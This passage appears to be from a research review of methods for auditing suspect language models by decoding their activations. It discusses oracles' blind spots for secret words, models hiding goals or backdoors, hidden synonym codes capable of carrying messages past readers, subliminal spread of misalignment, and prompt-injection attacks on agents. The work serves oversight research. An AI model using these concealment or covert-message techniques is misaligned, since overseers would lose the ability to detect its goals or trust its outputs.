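They trained copies of Qwen3-8B to hide one of five secret words: "leaf", "moon", "wave", "flag" or "book". They then trained several oracles on the same data, varying only which model supplied the activations. The table gives the results for suspects that would drop hints about their word and had been trained only on this game.

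| Source of the oracle's training activations | Exact word named | Word or a close associate named |
|---|---|---|
| The original model | 94% | 99% |
| A model hiding a different word | 71% | 86% |
| A model hiding the same word | 35% | 51% |

For suspects that had learned to refuse questions about their word, every oracle did worse and the differences were smaller.

Each oracle's blind spot was specific to the word hidden by the model it was trained on. The researchers also trained a model to hide both "leaf" and "moon". When an oracle trained on the "leaf" model's activations examined this model, it gave "leaf" a low probability and "moon" a much higher one. An oracle trained on the "moon" model's activations did the reverse.

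A probe on an oracle's own late-layer activations could still identify the secret word far more often than chance, so an investigator who read only the oracle's answers would have missed information the oracle still held. The word became less accessible as the oracle moved towards its answer, and switching off the oracle's training in layers 18 to 23 did the most to make it accessible again.

These results can be explained without deception. The oracle more likely learned to treat the secret word as background, because traces of the word were present in the training activations whatever the question was, and it was almost never the right answer. As the paper describes the set-up, each oracle was an adapter on the original Qwen3-8B, so it had never learned to keep the secret.

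An NLA could develop a similar blind spot. Suppose each of a suspect's activations is

h = m + u,

where m is the same in every activation and u varies with the text. The reconstructor's last step adds a learned constant, which can supply m without any help from the description. The verbaliser then earns nothing for mentioning m, even if m is the trace of a goal that the suspect always has. FVE would not reveal the omission either, because it measures variation around the average activation.

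In the auditing game, mentions of reward-model bias were most common at the marker that opens the assistant's turn. The trace of that motive evidently varied from token to token, which would have made the verbaliser more likely to mention it. A goal with a more uniform trace might not appear in the decoded text. Investigators could look for such a goal by describing the difference between the studied model's activations and those of the model it was fine-tuned from, as Blasi Núñez and colleagues did. Subtracting removes what the two models share and leaves what fine-tuning added.

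The evidence for blind spots comes from one 8-billion-parameter model, five secret words and one way of training oracles. Bersia and Gaintseva say that such words may not capture the complexity of hidden goals or backdoors (behaviours that appear only in response to a trigger). Their oracles did not start from the secretive models' weights, so the study does not test whether an oracle built from such a model would inherit its secrecy. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues raise a related concern that a model may be unable to put some information into words. For example, a model with a backdoor might be unable to name the trigger even though other tools can detect it.

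### Hidden codes in NLA descriptions

An NLA's verbaliser and reconstructor train together, so they could develop a private code. For example, the choice of synonyms could help the reconstructor without meaning anything to a human reader.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested for this by rewriting descriptions in ways that keep their meaning but would disrupt a code. If T(z) is the rewritten version of a description z, the loss in reconstruction is

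FVE(z) − FVE(T(z)).

A large loss from changing a description's form but not its meaning would suggest that the reconstructor had been relying on something other than that meaning. Paraphrasing the descriptions, reordering their bullet points and translating them into French each caused only a small loss, which did not grow during training. Cutting a description to two or three sentences or removing its contradictions caused a much larger loss, but these changes also remove information, so the larger loss is not clear evidence of a code.

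*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* reports an outside test on the released Qwen2.5-7B NLA. Another model paraphrased descriptions of 60 conversations. The test measured how far the rebuilt vector moved, as a percentage of its distance from the vector for a different conversation. The median paraphrase moved it by 2.1%, while shuffling the words moved it by 15.2%. The draft concludes that any shared convention lies in word order, not word choice. But word order also carries meaning in ordinary English, so shuffling could have the larger effect without any shared convention.

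About 5% of the paraphrases did far more damage, moving the vector by more than 25%, even though a language model judged that their meaning had not changed. A reader can't tell from the text which ones these are. The paraphrasing model was also closely related to the model behind the NLA, so it might have preserved wording habits the two shared.

These tests can detect only codes that help the reconstructor. Removing a message meant for another reader, such as a later copy of the model, would not affect reconstruction. A 500-token description with 50 places where either of two synonyms would do could carry a 50-bit message in those choices. NLA training does not reward such messages, so they would have to come from a disposition that the verbaliser inherited from the studied model.

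Fraser-Taliente and colleagues expect that NLA training would eventually produce codes if researchers pushed it far enough, though they have not seen this in their runs. The results so far therefore apply only to the verbalisers tested and the amount of training they had received, and researchers would need to repeat the tests after any further training.

### Subliminal learning

Text can also transmit a model's traits when nobody has encoded anything. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) instructed a teacher model to love owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They removed anything that was not a number and trained a student, a second copy of the original model, on the rest. The student became much more likely to name the owl as its favourite animal. Misalignment also spread this way, through numbers and other filtered text that looked harmless.

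The effect usually disappeared when the teacher and student came from different base models, and a simplified version of the researchers' mathematical argument suggests why. Suppose the teacher and student start with the same weights, and training changes the teacher's weights by a small amount d. On any input, the teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about Jd, where J is the matrix of derivatives of the outputs with respect to the weights. One small training step that makes the student imitate the teacher changes the student's weights by

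s = ηJᵀJd,

where η is the size of the step. The overlap between the two changes is

d · s = η‖Jd‖² ≥ 0.

The student therefore never moves away from the teacher's change, whatever the input is about. If the two models started from different weights, they would not share J, and the argument would fail.

Subliminal learning requires training, so a person or an auditing agent that only reads decoded text is not exposed to it. Cloud and colleagues found that showing a model the teacher's data in its prompt did not pass on the trait. In NLA training, the reconstructor learns from the verbaliser's text and starts from similar weights, but it learns to produce vectors rather than imitate the text, and investigators never sample text from it.

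The risk is greater if a laboratory reuses descriptions as training data, for example by training a new verbaliser to imitate an older one's descriptions. If the older verbaliser came from a dangerous model and the new one starts from that model's trusted ancestor, the two largely share their starting weights, which is the condition under which traits spread. Filtering the descriptions for harmful content would not be enough, because traits spread through Cloud and colleagues' data even after such filtering.

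The mathematical argument doesn't guarantee that the dangerous traits would spread. The older verbaliser differs from the ancestor by d = a + v, where a is the change that made the studied model dangerous and v is the change from verbaliser training. Imitation moves the student towards the sum of the two, and its overlap with the dangerous part alone is

a · s = η(‖Ja‖² + (Ja) · (Jv)),

which can be negative if the two changes affect the outputs in opposite ways. Cloud and colleagues did not test descriptions of activations, so how strongly they would transmit traits is an open question.

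Oracle training can create the same conditions without reusing any decoded text. Bauer and colleagues improved their oracles partly by training them to predict the studied model's own written reasoning. An oracle that starts from a trusted ancestor but learns to predict the dangerous model's text is imitating a model with nearly the same starting weights, so it could pick up some of the traits that investigators chose the ancestor to avoid. Using the ancestor's text for this part of the training would avoid the problem.

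## Using another model's weights or restricted answers instead

A verbaliser built from a trusted ancestor still shares most of its weights with the studied model. A laboratory can reduce that overlap by having an unrelated model write the descriptions. It can also replace the descriptions with answers chosen from a prepared list, or process the text before anyone reads it. An unrelated verbaliser mainly protects against manipulation and hidden messages, whereas prepared answers also limit how much hazardous knowledge the output can reveal.

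### Reading one model with another

Ghandeharioun and colleagues tried a mild version of this in the Patchscopes paper, using Vicuna 13B to describe activations from Vicuna 7B. They fitted a matrix and a constant to convert the smaller model's activations into the larger model's format. The 13B model's descriptions of these activations were generally closer to Wikipedia's descriptions of the same names than the 7B model's own descriptions were. Using the larger model helped less with Pythia, where the smaller model was already better at the task.

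This takes little compute because only the conversion needs training, but it adds little safety. Models from one family usually share much of their training, and the larger one probably encodes more hazardous knowledge.

Reading activations from a different model family is harder. Li and colleagues used the LatentQA method and data to train Ministral-8B on activations from Llama-3.1-8B. Its accuracy on six kinds of fact ranged from 0.00 to 0.20, whereas a Llama verbaliser reading Llama's activations scored 0.41 to 0.84. The Llama scores appear to be averages over 15 source layers and the Ministral scores come from layer 15 alone, but Llama still scored 0.30 to 0.83 at that layer. Ministral did know the facts, since it named the right currency for 85% of countries when given the text, but it named none correctly when given only Llama's activations.

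*Universal Activation Verbalizer* (2026) reports much better results with Qwen3-4B as the verbaliser and a separate adapter for each studied model and layer. The adapter turns an activation into a series of vectors that take the place of words in Qwen's prompt. In the first stage of training, Qwen's weights stay fixed while the adapter learns to produce vectors from which Qwen can reproduce the text the studied model read. In the second stage, the adapter and a LoRA on Qwen are trained together on about 950,000 questions and answers.

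The table gives results for activations from Llama-3.1-8B. BERTScore measures how close an answer is in meaning to the correct one, and higher is better.

| Verbaliser | BERTScore |
|---|---|
| Llama, trained with the new method | 0.379 |
| Llama, trained with LatentQA | 0.370 |
| Qwen3-4B, with a new adapter and a new LoRA | 0.369 |
| Llama, trained as an activation oracle | 0.362 |
| Qwen3-4B, with a new adapter only | 0.346 |
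| Llama, untrained (Patchscopes) | −0.147 |

Qwen described Llama's activations almost as well as Llama did. The score fell only slightly when the researchers reused a LoRA trained on Qwen's own activations and trained only a new adapter. Li and colleagues' verbaliser may have failed for lack of training, since the LatentQA dataset is far smaller and their method had no first stage of this kind.

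An unrelated verbaliser can also take less compute to train than self-decoding. For a 12-billion-parameter model, one pass through the training data took 14.3 GPU-hours with the small Qwen verbaliser and 33.6 when the model was its own verbaliser. Training still requires the studied model's activations, but researchers can save these once, using text they supply, without sampling any text from the model. They can then train the verbaliser without running the studied model again.

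This test, like those Li and colleagues criticised, asked only about the input, which was a passage of at most 64 tokens, so the scores are not evidence of privileged information. The researchers also removed the activation's contribution while keeping Qwen's LoRA. Qwen then did much worse on facts and summaries but still did fairly well on classification questions, so some of those answers came from its training.

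### Translating activations for an existing verbaliser

Kim, Mun and Han (2026), in *One Adapter Pair per Model*, avoid training a new verbaliser for each studied model. They give every model m an encoder Eₘ, which converts its activations into a shared format, and a decoder Dₘ, which converts them back. If a verbaliser was built for model c, an activation h from model m can reach it as

h′ = D_c(Eₘ(h)).

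The researchers developed the shared format with four models from different developers, using activations from matching points in the same texts, and then froze the format. Adding a new model requires training only an encoder and decoder for that model. For OLMo-2-7B, 10,000 matching points were enough.

They then gave translated activations to an unmodified NLA for Qwen2.5-7B. To measure how much information survived translation, they trained a classifier to identify from a description which of nine kinds of text the activation came from, such as maths problems or toxic comments. The classifier was right for 95.3% of descriptions of Qwen2.5-7B's own activations. For translated activations, it was right for 88.2% to 94.4% of descriptions for the four original models and 84.9% for OLMo.

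Details were less consistent. For one text, the NLA's description of Qwen2.5-7B's own activation mentioned cancer and prevention trials. Its descriptions of the translated activations mentioned ageing and cancer, prostate-cancer imaging, or a debate about cancer and diet. NLAs are also more reliable about themes than about details when they read the model they were built for.

Some models are incompatible with this approach. Kim and colleagues first checked whether a simple linear mapping could match each candidate model's activations to Llama's. Every candidate scored either at least 90% or at most 5%, and they dropped the low scorers. A laboratory's suspect model might be incompatible too.

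*SAEVerbalizer* (2026) applies a similar idea to sparse autoencoder features. For each new model, it trains an adapter to convert the model's feature directions into the input format of an existing verbaliser, so the verbaliser needs no retraining.

### Which risks an unrelated verbaliser reduces

Another experiment by Kim and colleagues suggests that the text reflects the tendencies of the model that finishes the computation. They took an activation from halfway through one model and had another model's upper layers complete the processing. The predicted next token matched the second model's usual choice 72% to 88% of the time, 7.5 to 27.2 percentage points more often than the two models ordinarily agree. When Llama supplied the activation and Qwen completed a sentence about which AI model it was, the answer was "I am Qwen". The researchers apparently replaced the activation only at the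 last position, so the second model could also draw on its own processing of the earlier words, which probably strengthened the effect.

An unrelated verbaliser is therefore unlikely to reproduce a deceptive model's way of writing. It also doesn't share the studied model's starting weights, which subliminal learning usually seems to need. The studied model could still influence the text through its activations, but only in ways that survive conversion to the verbaliser's format.

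The effect on hazardous knowledge depends on how much of that knowledge the verbaliser itself contains. A capable general-purpose model may contain as much chemistry knowledge as the suspect model. A small model, or one trained without dangerous material, would be less able to fill gaps in an activation with working instructions. In the *Universal Activation Verbalizer* tests, a Qwen verbaliser with 0.6 billion parameters scored 0.323 and one with 14 billion scored 0.388, so a small verbaliser can handle simple questions reasonably well.

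Choosing a verbaliser because it lacks dangerous knowledge is only a proposal, and it has two weaknesses. The verbaliser may be unable to name a dangerous concept it has never learned. And if the activation contains the answer itself, as some activations did in the TULIP experiments, the verbaliser may still be able to write it down.

### Ranking prepared concepts

A tool that can only choose among prepared answers cannot write a recipe or an argument. In the simplest version, investigators compare an activation oracle's probabilities for "yes" and "no". More informative versions use a long list of answers.

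*Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* introduces Concept Lens, which ranks concepts such as "black hole" by how well they match an activation. To score a candidate, the researchers insert it into a fixed prompt that asks the model to remember the concept and then continues with a sentence about Paris. They take the model's activations over that sentence, subtract the part common to all concepts, and average the rest. They then use a lens such as the Jacobian lens to compare the direction of the result with that of the activation under study. Scoring involves no sampling because people supply the whole prompt.

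They tested the method on 2,400 fill-in-the-blank questions, each with an unstated intermediate step, using five models with 8 to 70 billion parameters. When they made sure the candidates included the right concept, scoring put it in the top ten for 80.2% to 98.8% of the questions, depending on the model and lens. Compiling a list that included the right concept was harder. A fixed list of 38,400 concepts contained it for only 25.7% of the questions, and an earlier method that relied on this list put it in the top ten for 21.7%.

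Concept Lens raises that figure to 36.6% or 54.5%, depending on the lens, by generating candidates for each activation. It takes tokens the lens ranks highly, such as "black", and has the studied model complete them. The studied model generates text in this step, so it violates the strict and middle readings of a "no text" rule even if people see only the final ranking. Another model could propose the candidates instead. Given the right first token and the original prompt, the studied models completed the concept correctly 89.9% of the time, and a different model with similar knowledge could probably do this too.

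Preparing Concept Lens for a 27-billion-parameter model took 0.1 hours on an A100 processor, using an existing lens. Building the fixed list took 20 to 30 hours and cost at least $1,500 in fees. The researchers estimate that a method that trains models to write free-form phrases needs 2,000 to 4,000 hours for one layer.

### Scoring prepared explanations

Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States*, scored whole sentences instead of concepts. They studied indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something that an AI agent will read, such as an email. They prepared 128 statements about what the model might have noticed, including 32 unrelated ones as controls. For each statement, they added a question with options A and B to the start of the model's reasoning and read the probabilities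 of the two letters. They asked every question twice, with the options swapped, and averaged:

s = ½ [P₁(A) + P₂(B)].

Here P₁ and P₂ are the probabilities in the first and second orders. A in the first order and B in the second both mean that the statement is true, so the average cancels any general preference for one letter.

In seven of the eight models, the largest of which has 2.8 trillion parameters, the best statement detected injections with an AUC of 0.837 to 0.947. Linear probes did better, at 0.934 to 0.979 across all eight. The researchers chose the best statement and the best probe layer using the test results, so both ranges somewhat overstate performance.

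The statements can also suggest what a probe is responding to. To rank them, the researchers computed

B = √(αγ),

where α is the strength of the rank correlation between the statement's scores and the probe's, and γ is the statement's own AUC, rescaled so that guessing gives 0 and perfection gives 1. For example, a correlation of 0.5 and an AUC of 0.9 give γ = 0.8 and B ≈ 0.63. The obvious statement, "Prompt-injection risk is present", never ranked first and came 87th for one model. For two models, the top statement was that a tool's output contained a directive about how to respond.

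Researchers who read only the probabilities of two answers are not exposed to recipes or arguments, and the model has almost no room to pass on a hidden message. However, the answers come from the studied model itself, not a separate verbaliser. A model that had learned to conceal what it noticed might favour the false answer. It would be harder to mislead a probe in this way.

An NLA's reconstructor can also score prepared explanations, without writing any text. In *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, it ruled out descriptions of the wrong subject but was poor at catching a single false claim. It did little better with more false claims. The original description scored higher than alternatives with two or four false claims less than two thirds of the time.

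### Fixed vocabularies

Probes and sparse autoencoders give only numbers. Their main drawback is that people usually have to train new probes and name new features for each model. Kim and colleagues developed a shared format that could reduce this work. They trained one probe for each of nine properties on the four original models, then applied the probes unchanged to OLMo. The average AUC was 0.959, compared with 0.966 on the original models. A laboratory could therefore train probes on trusted models and use them on a compatible suspect model without collecting labelled examples from it.

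A single sparse autoencoder also worked across models. When two models read the same text, they typically shared about 24 of their 32 active features. This was equally true of OLMo, which was not used to train the autoencoder. The names people give to features in one model should therefore often fit the same features in another.

Huang, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Concept Decoders*, combine a fixed vocabulary with a verbaliser. Their encoder scores an activation h against 32,768 learned concepts, keeps the 16 strongest at each token and discards the rest:

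h′ = W₂ · Top₁₆(W₁h + b).

The matrix W₁ and the constant b produce the scores, and W₂ turns the 16 scores that are kept back into a vector. The verbaliser answers questions using only these vectors. To train the system, the researchers passed the activations from 16 tokens of web text through the encoder and had the verbaliser predict the next 16 tokens. They then froze the encoder and trained the verbaliser on questions about what the studied model had assumed about a user.

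After training on 36 million tokens of web text, the restricted system answered multiple-choice questions about a user's age and gender about as well as a LatentQA verbaliser, which receives the full activations. It did worse on some more complex tasks.

This restriction applies to what the verbaliser receives, but controlling the text channel requires restricting what it writes. The verbaliser is a copy of the studied model with a LoRA, so it can still add that model's knowledge to its output.

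Investigators could remove the sampled text by leaving out the verbaliser and reading the concepts' names directly, but the names can be hard to interpret. In one test, where the right answer was that the user was male, the relevant concepts were "Jeff" and "Luis". Investigators could also keep the verbaliser and allow it only multiple-choice answers, as in the test about users.

### Processing the text before anyone reads it

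A laboratory that wants free text can still have another model paraphrase it before people read it. Paraphrasing should disrupt messages hidden in the choice of synonyms while keeping the plain meaning. The best evidence that most of the meaning survives comes from the monitorability draft. After an outside model rewrote an NLA's descriptions, the reconstructor could still match 91.7% of them to the right activation out of 40, the same share as before, though a few rewrites did serious damage.

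That experiment used paraphrasing to look for a private code, not to remove one. There seems to be no published test of whether paraphrasing destroys a message that researchers have hidden in decoded text. Paraphrasing also does little to reduce the other two risks, because an accurate paraphrase of a recipe still works, and many persuasive arguments remain persuasive when reworded.

A short summary would leave less room for both instructions and hidden messages, but it would also lose information. Summarising decoded text to make it safer is still a proposal.

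An automated reader can go further and report only a verdict. Anthropic's screening of training episodes for Claude Opus 4.8 worked this way. Kim and colleagues' classifier reduced each description to one of nine labels. This protects people from hazardous knowledge and persuasive text as long as nobody opens the stored descriptions. Deleting the descriptions after classification would be safer, but then nobody could check a surprising verdict.

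If the automated reader is a language model, instructions in a description might still influence its verdict. In the hardest settings Dong and colleagues tested, instructions hidden in the text that agents read succeeded in 47.2% of attempts against Qwen3-8B and 34.6% against Qwen3.5-27B. Their defence monitors the agent's activations with a probe and adds a short warning to the agent's reasoning when the probe detects an injection. This reduced the success rates to 2.9% and 0%. They did not test decoded text, so it is unclear how often a verbaliser would write text that worked as an instruction or how well the defence would work on such text. A simple classifier that cannot follow instructions would avoid the problem, but it could report only the categories it was trained to recognise.

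### Hypotheses nobody thought to test

Prepared answers help only if they include the right one, and even the long fixed list in the Concept Lens tests usually didn't. Hidden goals would probably be harder to list, because a goal can combine many concepts and depend on particular circumstances.

Free text can suggest an explanation that nobody had listed. When Llama-3.1-8B refused a harmful request, the reason in its response was typically the user's safety, but the reason in the output of Huang and colleagues' verbaliser was legal liability, which a list of possible reasons might well have omitted. The researchers then checked the concepts the verbaliser had received and found that several related to liability were active. This supports the explanation but does not prove that concern about liability caused the refusal.

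A laboratory could divide the work in a similar way. An unrelated verbaliser would describe a few activations to suggest hypotheses, and investigators would test these on many more activations with probes or prepared statements. People would see some free text, but none of it would come from the studied model's weights, and most of the evidence would be numbers. For hazardous technical knowledge, even the first step might reveal too much, so investigators might have to rely on answers prepared by experts.

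The plan depends on whether an unrelated verbaliser can detect something important that is not in the suspect model's input. So far, tests of these verbalisers have mostly measured whether they can recover the content or general type of a text the suspect model had just read. A useful next test would be to apply one to a model with a secret word or hidden goal, as researchers have already done with verbalisers built from the suspect model or its ancestor.
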